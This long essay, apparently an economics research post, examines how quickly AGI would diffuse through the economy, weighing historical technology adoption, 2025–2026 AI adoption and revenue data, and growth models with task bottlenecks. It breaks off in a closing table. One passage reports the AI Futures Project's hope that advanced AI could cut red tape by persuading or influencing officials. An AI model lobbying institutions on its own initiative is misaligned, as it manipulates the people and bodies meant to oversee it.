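How long a technology takes to spread depends on both the technology and the country. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that much the same countries lead in one technology after another, so something about the countries must matter, such as their incomes, schools or laws. But Fink and colleagues attribute 44% of the variation in lags directly to differences between technologies and only 14% to differences between countries. AGI could spread unusually fast if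 it needed less from its users than earlier technologies did, though countries that were slow to get electricity and telephones would probably be among the later adopters again.

### Which causes of delay would AGI remove?

The histories point to six main causes of delay. AGI on the demanding definition would affect them very differently.

| Cause | Example from the past | Effect of AGI |
|---|---|---|
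| Redesign of the workplace | Motors gave their main benefit only in factories with a new layout | Shortens it, since AI can plan and carry out the changes, but the remaining staff must still accept them |
| Scarce skills | Few architects knew how to design an electric factory | Removes it wherever there is enough compute to run more copies |
| Old equipment still in use | Owners kept steam-era mills that worked | Leaves it in place unless AI makes new equipment much cheaper to run |
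| Uncertainty | Owners could not tell what a new layout would earn | Shortens it through better forecasts and quicker trials |
| Missing complementary inventions | Motors needed regional power networks, and computers needed the web | Shortens it, though somebody still has to build and test the inventions |
| Regulation | Town governments held back the growth of utilities | Leaves it in place, since lawmakers and officials decide |

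Old equipment did much to delay electrification. An owner who already has a plant compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old mill spends $60 on running costs for each roll of cloth. A new electric mill would spend $45 on running costs and $30 on the building and machines, or $75 in total, so the owner keeps the old one. Someone with no mill would have to pay the $30 for either kind, so they would choose electricity. The new technology then spreads only as fast as old mills wear out or new ones open.

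If AI and robots cut the new mill's running costs to $20, its full cost would be $50, and the owner would do better to abandon the old mill even though it still worked perfectly. The more AGI lowered costs, the weaker this cause of delay would be, and a large enough saving would overcome it. It would hardly apply to offices. An insurer that replaces its claims staff has no building to write off, although it may owe them severance pay and will lose any knowledge they never wrote down.

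AGI could also increase uncertainty. If robots improved every few months, a factory owner might put off buying any, as households once waited for next year's computer. A firm that rents AI by the hour has much less reason to wait, because the supplier can upgrade it at any time.

AI could presumably design most complementary inventions quickly, since it would end the shortage of inventors that caused part of the delay in the past. But it would still have to wait for some results. Testing whether a new factory coating lasts five years may take five years, unless the AI finds a reliable way to predict the answer.

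### Would organisations still change at human speed?

Narayanan and Kapoor think more capable AI would make little difference to how fast it spreads. In *AGI is not a milestone* they say firms would still have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments and societies would have to adapt their laws and norms. They expect this to take decades, as it did with past technologies, and do not think the effects would arrive suddenly at any level of capability.

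*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the obstacles to adoption lie outside AI systems, so better AI cannot remove them. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. No airline can replace the system by itself. The guide also notes that OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their work. It treats this as a sign that AI companies are coming to accept how much effort adoption takes. That is a fair point about current AI, but AGI could do the engineers' work. Air traffic control is the better example because a lack of agreement is holding back its modernisation.

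Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning in high-stakes decisions, where it predicts what people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. They found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that newer methods can fail in ways nobody foresaw. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

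*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), argues that these examples show only the most cautious users, and that the boldest will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold long meetings, buy the software, connect it to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by typing in the treatment plan. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and argues that such AI is easy to adopt at work because it is general and in some ways resembles a human assistant.

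The group also cares less about the average firm than about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they could quickly use AI to build much better AI. The group expects this better AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It accepts that adoption would be harder in industry, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

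The two sides disagree about some facts, but they are also partly describing different things. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision and is responsible for it. The 76% figure shows that a tool can spread fast without an institution's approval, but it doesn't show that a hospital would let AI treat patients alone. The sepsis case is more relevant to that question. Both sides use the same study of American adults in August 2024, which found that 40% had used generative AI but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a single session can shape a government's policy. That is true of some decisions, but if AI did most of the work in an economy, its share of working hours would be much higher.

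The boldest users set the pace of adoption only where they can take over the work of cautious ones. An AI-run accountancy firm could serve a rival's clients within weeks, so a few bold founders might be enough to change the industry. But a bold hospital can't treat a cautious hospital's patients two hundred miles away until it has built wards there and got permission to open them.

The larger disagreement is about what AI would be able to do. *AGI is not a milestone* asks readers to imagine a much better version of o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. It could find any web page it needed and run any program, but it couldn't learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this system would arguably count as AGI but would still fail badly at many real tasks. They are surely right that it would have to spread slowly. But it wouldn't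 be AGI on the demanding definition, and it couldn't be a drop-in worker because it couldn't learn the job by doing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly developers could put them on the road and gather experience. The AI Futures Project, which has in mind systems that learn at least as well as people, answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But it does suggest that development took two decades because of the kind of AI used. An AI that learned better would need fewer miles of driving, although regulators might still want many miles before they trusted it.

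Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI would change nothing suddenly is therefore convincing for the AGI they describe but much less so for AI that could do all work. They partly accepted this in Asterisk, in their concession about strong AGI. Their point about collective decisions applies to both kinds of AI. If AGI designed a perfect air traffic system tomorrow, governments, airlines and controllers would still have to agree to switch to it.

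The AI Futures Project hopes that AI could cut red tape by persuading the institutions involved. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, have since cast doubt on that prediction. They found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But persuading one person to donate doesn't show that AI could get a dozen institutions with conflicting interests to agree, so the AI Futures Project's hope remains a conjecture.

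### When Israel took in a wave of skilled immigrants

If AGI would enter the economy as immigrants do, as Byrnes suggests, then episodes of mass immigration are a better guide than the electric motor. One of the largest began when the Soviet Union relaxed its limits on emigration, and immigration raised Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994 (Rachel Friedberg, *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, 2001). The immigrants were unusually well educated, and Israel let them become citizens and work as soon as they arrived.

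Israel's unemployment rate rose to about 11% in 1992 and was back near 7% by 1995, so most of the immigrants found some kind of work within a few years. Much of that work was well below their training. More engineers arrived than Israel already had, and many took manual jobs. Zvi Eckstein and Yoram Weiss (2004), in *On the Wage Growth of Immigrants*, found that the wages of highly skilled immigrants grew by about 8% a year over their first ten years, enough to more than double, but still did not catch up with those of comparable Israelis.

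Equipment took longer to adjust than employment. Sarit Cohen and Chang-Tai Hsieh found in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* that the wages of existing workers fell in 1990 and 1991 while the return on capital rose, as one would expect when many more people share the same machines. The higher return set off an investment boom, which Israel financed largely by borrowing abroad. By 1997, wages and the return on capital were back at their earlier levels.

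This episode supports Byrnes up to a point. An economy absorbed a great deal of new labour in years rather than decades, and nobody had to redesign it first. AGI would also avoid some of the immigrants' delays, such as the year spent learning Hebrew. But good engineers could not all get engineering jobs right away, because there were not enough until firms had invested. Copies of an AI engineer would face the same shortage if firms lacked the equipment and projects for them.

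Israel's population also grew much more slowly, by an eighth over about four years, whereas the labour supply in Cunningham's example doubles every year. And Israel could borrow from countries that were not seeing the same surge in labour. If AGI reached every large economy at once, they would all want to invest at the same time, and they could not all use money and machines from abroad.

### New shops and old ones

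The argument about AI-run rivals has a historical parallel in American retailing. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that virtually all of the industry's growth in output per worker came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Improvements at shops that stayed open added very little.

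This supports the view that new businesses can bypass reluctant ones. The industry could get better methods even if the owners of inefficient shops did not adopt them, because customers could go elsewhere. A forecast of the industry's progress based on how quickly existing shops changed would have been far too pessimistic.

However, established national chains opened many of the most productive new shops, while many of the shops that closed were single-shop businesses. The chains already had suppliers, finance and a way of working that they could repeat in other towns. This resembles Patel's idea of copying a successful company, except that large, established companies did the copying. Similarly, the firms that used AGI to displace others might be existing ones that had adopted it early, in which case the decisions of at least a few existing managers would matter a great deal.

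The change in retailing also took years, because a chain had to find a site, build the shop and stock it every time it expanded. An AI-run supermarket would still have to do this, though an AI-run accountancy firm could skip nearly all of it.

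## Does today's slow adoption show delay or missing ability?

Productive new shops transformed American retailing in the 1990s, but AI has not yet transformed most industries in a similar way. One explanation is that AI could already do much of the work, but firms have not yet changed to use it. Another is that AI can't do the work yet. If the first is right, today's adoption figures are an early measurement of the diffusion gap. If the second is right, the gap has not begun for most work, and slow adoption now is weak evidence of how fast AGI would spread.

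### "Cope", and a reply from Anthropic

Patel thinks slow adoption shows missing ability. In December 2025 he called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse that lets people avoid admitting how much the models still can't do. He thinks firms would find AGI easier to take on than a new employee, so he infers that AI they are slow to take on is not AGI. In his view, the main ability missing is learning on the job. AI companies pay for special exercises that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which a quick learner would not need. He also thinks the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so an AI that matches the median worker may be worth less than the comparison suggests.

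In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI models are improving fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast but follows that improvement. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

His best evidence is the adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is very easy to set up, and a developer at a large company has as much reason to use it as one at a start-up. But individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months earlier than large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, executives have to decide whether it is worth perhaps $50 million, and somebody has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

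This is a good way to look for delay because the product is the same for start-ups and old companies. But the tool may be less useful at an old company, whose code may be sprawling where a start-up's is new and tidy. Amodei was also speaking informally about his own customers. Even if he is right, his example shows a delay of months, not decades.

He also conceded to Patel that he does not believe AI is basically at AGI, and said that everyone in Washington would know if it had reached what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said deployment is blocked partly because AI is not yet reliable enough at operating a computer, which is a missing ability rather than a delay by customers. Patel replied that better computer use would not be enough for him. He still hires people to do jobs such as choosing clips from a transcript, because models do these jobs only fairly well and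 he can't coach the models to improve.

Amodei and Patel's underlying disagreement is about whether AI has to learn on the job to be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei thinks it may not have to, because a coding agent can read a company's whole codebase and immediately pick up what would take a new engineer months to learn. Patel replies that few other jobs keep such a complete written record.

Amodei's spending plans suggest that he takes delay seriously. He said that he could not order a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue arrived even one year late. He thought trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or at the outside five. (He was also answering the charge that Anthropic bought too little compute for a company that believed its own forecasts.)

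### Few new users, much heavier use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. These percentages count a two-person roofing company the same as a bank, so they don't show what share of the country's work is done in firms that use AI.

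In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found a much higher share of firms using AI, about 70%. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The share of firms that "use AI" evidently depends a lot on who is asked and what counts as use.

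*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, asked about more ambitious uses. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The reason may be delay, if firms are still reorganising and will benefit later, as in the J-curve, or missing ability, if the agents aren't good enough. Profits might also stay flat because competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case the AI is working well but the survey question doesn't detect it.

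Spending by heavy users has grown much faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which describes the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. The number of customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900.

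Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than even the company forecast. AI companies often report annualised revenue, or a run rate, which projects sales from a recent period over a full year. According to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), Anthropic's run rate was approaching $7 billion in October 2025, and its best case for 2026 was $26 billion. The actual figure on 31 October 2026 was $81 billion, according to the filing cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

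The share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth in eight months, while some firms that already used it multiplied their spending on it. For those firms, most of the growth in spending came after they adopted AI. The reason isn't clear from the figures, because the models improved over that year and customers also had time to rebuild their procedures around them.

### Software, where adoption is no longer the problem

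Software development is the best place to look for limits other than adoption, because many developers already use AI for most of their coding. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues follow a company under a management target they call a "2x mandate". Developers there submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of these.

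The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped by letting more pull requests go without human review, not by getting reviewers to work faster. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none.

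Developers merged the AI's code into the product as often as other code, after allowing for author, month and size. But it drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

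The differences per change are small, so most of the extra burden comes from the number of changes. If the amount of code tripled, AI wrote 90% of it, and each AI-written piece needed 12% more review, people would have to do about 3.3 times as much reviewing. Many projects review less instead. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

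If people stop reviewing an AI's work and faults in the finished product become more common, the reviews were making up for an ability the AI lacked. If faults don't become more common, the delay came from the company, which was slow to drop a habit. A high acceptance rate can't show which is the case, because tired reviewers also accept faulty work.

Even plentiful code does not guarantee plentiful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. One would get these numbers if coding took about 36% of the time needed for a release, AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. (The real process is surely messier, and some of the extra coding may have been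 of little value.)

The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, checking that it works, or waiting for approval. AGI could do much of that, but it could not as easily make more people want to download another app. Limited demand therefore limits the value of software, however well AI writes it.

Anthropic is a useful case because it has access to its own best models and no reason to avoid them. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code, but he estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By September, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase, according to Financial Express. But Anthropic's headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300.

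Slow adoption can hardly explain that hiring. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 1,200% over twelve months, so each employee was supporting far more business than before, but the company still found thousands more people worth paying. If it had AGI on the demanding definition and enough compute, it could have run more copies of Claude instead.

### Patel's revenue test

Patel also uses AI companies' revenue as a rough measure of the missing ability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasons that customers would pay trillions for AI that could do their work. In December 2025 he estimated that revenue would have to be roughly 10,000 times larger to reach that level, and he concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

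His number was too pessimistic even then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times what it was a year earlier, which implies an annual rate of about $14 billion in autumn 2025. The table adds Anthropic's revenue and compares the total with two wage figures. The lower, $10 trillion, is the least that "tens of trillions" could mean. The higher, $50 trillion, is roughly what Patel later gave for all human wages, including builders' and nurses'.

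| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised | About $14 billion (unconfirmed) | About $50 billion (unconfirmed for November) |
| Anthropic, annualised | About $7 billion (from the company) | $81 billion (from its filing) |
| Both together | About $21 billion | About $131 billion |
| Wages of $10 trillion, as a multiple | About 480 | About 76 |
| Wages of $50 trillion, as a multiple | About 2,400 | About 380 |

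The gap was therefore about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and is now between two and two and a half. Comparing $50 trillion with Anthropic's 2025 revenue alone, which was $4.6 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), gives a gap of four orders of magnitude. Patel also predicted that by 2030 the models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars without automating all knowledge work. Two companies have already passed an annual rate of $100 billion, so revenue is growing much faster than he expected.

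The OpenAI figure is uncertain because reports conflict. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had publicly put it at close to $50 billion at the end of September. But on 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that it was nearing $70 billion.

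Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, explains that run rates are informal and that a company can base one on a quarter, a month or a single day. Revenue for a whole quarter is more reliable. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's unconfirmed figure was $10 billion. Multiplying their total by four gives $108 billion a year, which leaves the gap much the same.

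Revenue also understates how much people gain from AI. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so more than a billion people use it each week without paying. The table also leaves out Google and every other supplier, and models anyone can download and run.

Competition is a bigger problem for the test. Knowledge workers earn $10 trillion. Suppose AI did a tenth of their work, and competition between suppliers pushed its price down to 5% of the wages it replaced. AI would be doing work worth $1 trillion, but its suppliers would collect only $50 billion, less than Anthropic's run rate today. Customers might be willing to pay trillions for AGI, as Patel says, but competition could keep the price far below that.

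However, some AI revenue has little to do with replacing labour. Firms pay for trials that they later abandon, and ChatGPT's advertising recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use. This revenue tracks use better than subscription revenue does, but a business can use a lot of AI without getting much done.

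Patel's test makes it very unlikely that AI already does most knowledge work, since suppliers would then have to be charging tiny fractions of a wage. But the test doesn't show why AI isn't doing that work. Revenue would be low if AI lacked the ability, and also if AI were capable but firms were slow to use it. To conclude that AI lacks the ability, Patel also needs his claim that firms would quickly hire AI that could do the job, which is the point in dispute.

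### Observations that could tell them apart

The two explanations make different predictions about other things, and some of them are possible to check.

| What happens | If firms are slow | If AI lacks ability | Can anyone check now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better model comes out | Use keeps climbing at its old pace | Use jumps within weeks | Partly |
| New firms organise themselves around AI | They outgrow old rivals with hardly any staff | They grow, but must keep hiring | Partly |
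| A firm uses AI wherever it can | Few people remain in the work | People still direct and correct the AI | Yes, in software |
| A model stays the same for years | Use of it keeps growing | Use soon levels off | Only with suppliers' records |

OpenAI's recent sales look like a test of the first prediction. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September 2026 and then stalled, which Hindustan Times's sources blame largely on the poor reception of its successor, GPT-6.2. Customers who had already completed legal and security reviews seem to have adjusted their spending within weeks based on how good the model was, which fits the missing-ability explanation.

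But one company's sales also change when customers switch suppliers. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's was roughly flat from the end of September to the end of November. OpenAI had also been cutting its prices aggressively, which could have increased its sales without any new ability. A proper test would measure total use across all suppliers at constant prices. Even if that jumped, we would learn mostly about firms that already used AI and very little about those that had never tried it.

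The prediction about new firms is more revealing, because a new firm has no old procedures to change. If today's AI could do nearly all office work and only existing firms' habits were slowing adoption, somebody could found the accountancy firm with no human staff and take clients from existing firms. Investors have had plenty of money for AI and a strong incentive to fund such a firm. Start-ups do adopt AI earlier, as Amodei says, but no well-known start-up has replaced its larger rivals while employing almost nobody, and the reluctance of existing firms can't explain why.

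The absence of such a firm is not conclusive, because licences and cautious customers might explain some of it and a new firm needs a few years to grow. But together with the hiring at Anthropic, it makes missing ability the better explanation of why AI has not taken over whole jobs. Delay matters more for tasks that AI already does well, such as writing code, where the keenest users are months ahead of the rest. Most firms' light use of today's AI is therefore weak evidence that AGI will take decades to spread. Rapid growth in spending by programmers also doesn't show that hospitals or factories would move as fast.

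Testing the last prediction in the table would provide the clearest evidence. An AI company could follow customers who stayed with one unchanged model and see whether they gave it more work each month. Since the model would be no better, any growth would have to come from the customers' own learning and reorganisation. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers rose ninefold, but that rise also reflects the effect of several new models.

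## What if AI can do almost every task but not all of them?

If missing abilities are the main thing keeping today's AI out of whole jobs, AI may gain them one at a time. An economy could then spend years with AI that does nearly every task. That economy may be transformed much less than one with AGI, because tasks depend on each other. A restaurant with an endless supply of cooked meals and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can reach.

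### What the last twentieth of the work is worth

Economists describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. An elasticity of zero means two things must be used in fixed proportions, such as one driver for each van. A very high elasticity means they are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of flour. If the elasticity between two tasks is one half and one of them becomes 10% cheaper, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. Whenever the elasticity is below one, no amount of the other tasks can make up for leaving one out.

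Suppose the elasticity is one half, all tasks count equally, and output starts at 1. If AI makes a share s of the tasks a times as productive, output becomes:

Y = 1 / (s/a + (1 − s))

If AI makes 95% of tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 1/(0.95/10 + 0.05), or about 6.9 times its original level. If productivity on those tasks becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output reaches its maximum of 1/0.05, or 20 times its original level. Similarly, if a trip takes 95 minutes by plane and five minutes on foot, an infinitely fast plane only cuts the total from 100 minutes to five.

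This assumes that everybody stays in the same job. But if AI did 95% of tasks without help, the people who used to do them could move to the other 5%. Twenty times as many workers would do twenty times as much of that work, and the ceiling on output would rise from 20 to 400. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a formula for AI research that gives the same ceiling. In practice, some accountants would be bad electricians and others would refuse to retrain, so the real ceiling would be somewhere between 20 and 400.

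If AI can do every task, there is no remainder and this ceiling disappears. The table shows how the ceiling changes as the remainder shrinks. It also includes an elasticity of 0.3, the value *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for the American economy.

| Share of tasks AI can't do | Ceiling at 0.5, workers stay | Ceiling at 0.5, workers move | Ceiling at 0.3, workers stay | Ceiling at 0.3, workers move |
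|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| None | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 95% to 99% lifts the ceiling on the economy's size far more than raising it from 50% to 90%. But even the lower ceilings leave room for a lot of growth. At 2% a year, an economy takes about 150 years to become twenty times as large. If AI took it there in twenty years, growth would average 16% a year. A few tasks that AI can't do would limit how large the economy could get, but growth toward that limit could still be fast.

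The remaining tasks would also become very profitable to automate. In the example where 95% of tasks become ten times as productive, the other 5% take up about 34% of all spending because they are now scarce compared with the rest. A firm that built a robot electrician would then have a much bigger market than it would today.

### Why better computers did not speed up growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI. It starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Work that is essential but hard to improve therefore ends up limiting growth.

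Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the argument to research. If AI automates most of the steps in producing new ideas, the remaining steps can still prevent explosive growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses this point to argue that automating most tasks is very different from automating all of them. But Aghion, Jones and Jones also find that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

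Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), and neither electricity nor computers changed that average.

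Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti calculated how much output would rise if AI made some kinds of work unlimited and changed nothing else. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for about a third. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of it unlimited would raise output by only 19% (their draft gives 18%, but their formula gives 19%).

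That figure is low partly because it assumes that the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they all moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, they would double the labour available there, and the same formula would give a rise of 48%. That gain is more than twice as large, though still far from an explosion, and it depends on whether people change jobs.

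Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but the machines had kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Growth came mostly from automating more tasks, because the tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks. They asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, which they call a heroic measurement. With a lower elasticity, the figure falls to 57%.

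In their simulations of the future, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether AI can eventually do every task or never does the last 3% makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if AI can do everything. Otherwise it falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their own work.

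In the other version, machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would limit growth before then. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, well above US growth of 2.4% in 2025.

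### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and compute keeps growing. In his model, people and computers can both do any piece of work:

Work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to do one person's share)

AGI means that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work, where "compute" includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. The amount needed for some jobs may still be enormous, in which case it makes sense to leave them to people.

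He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His suggested examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing, though people would still value it.

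Restrepo shows that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People would not keep any kind to themselves by specialising in what they do relatively well, as countries do when they trade. Suppose people did all the repairs and computers did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would have more of everything except repairs, which would become the bottleneck. It would then be worth using some of the compute for repairs.

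Once computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, people and compute simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + C)

Q is total compute, C is the compute needed to replace everyone's labour, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Output is now linear in compute, so each extra unit adds the same amount.

Suppose that a unit of compute produces $2 of output, that the economy has 100 units, and that people's labour produces as much as another 100 units. Output is $400, and half of it goes to workers. If compute grows to 900 units, output rises to $2,000. Workers still receive $200 in total, which is now a tenth of output.

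The wage of each worker approaches the cost of the compute that would replace them. If replacing an hour of an electrician's work takes 15 units of compute at $2 each, the electrician earns $30 an hour. Nobody would pay more, because the compute would be cheaper. The limit also applies to supplementary work. A potter whose work would take 15 units to replace must earn less than $30, or somebody would automate the pottery. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. His proof assumes that workers could always produce things in the old way, and he acknowledges that it fails if they had to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources.

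Using AI for science raises growth further. If compute grows at rate g, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. In this model, output growth explodes only if compute growth does.

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or AI capability is the main limit on automation. If AI can do a great deal of work but compute is scarce, automation is gradual and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, they automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and some people's wages fall suddenly.

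Restrepo's model supports the idea that AGI could remove the human limit on growth, but it can't show that adoption would be quick. He is studying a different question and assumes a competitive economy that always uses its labour and compute to maximise output. That assumption makes adoption irrelevant in the model by ruling out delays such as managers hesitating or contracts taking a year to negotiate.

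### Could physical work stay out of reach?

Restrepo's results require AI that can do physical work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that some of this work may be impossible or too expensive to automate. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines, while chess and algebra are comparatively easy. If even one essential physical task always needs people, they keep a share of income no matter how much compute there is.

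In Bara's illustrative numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Compute is sufficient to automate all cognitive work after 11.5 years, but not all physical work until year 92. If compute doubled every year, it would be sufficient for all physical work after about 27 years, and better robot software would shorten the wait further.

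Tasks that AI can't do would protect wages more than they would slow growth. Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between cognitive and physical work, so more cognitive work can raise output without limit. If people did all the physical work forever, and each kind of work had equal weight, output would still grow at half the rate of compute. With an elasticity of one half, growth would eventually stop unless people became better at the physical work or more people did it.

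No physical task seems permanently impossible for machines, either. An electrician can rewire a house using a body and brain that are limited in size and run on a few meals a day. This proves that a physical system can do the job, though not that anyone will soon build one cheaply. Bara accepts that if the cost is finite and compute keeps growing, machines will eventually take over this work too. His model is therefore most useful for the years before AGI, when AI can do an electrician's paperwork but can't yet rewire a house.

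### Which bottlenecks would outlast AGI?

AGI on the demanding definition would remove some possible bottlenecks but not others.

| Possible bottleneck | Would it remain after AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical dexterity | No | AI that can't do skilled physical work isn't yet AGI |
| Experiments that take time | Partly | AI can run more of them at once, but some results take years to appear |
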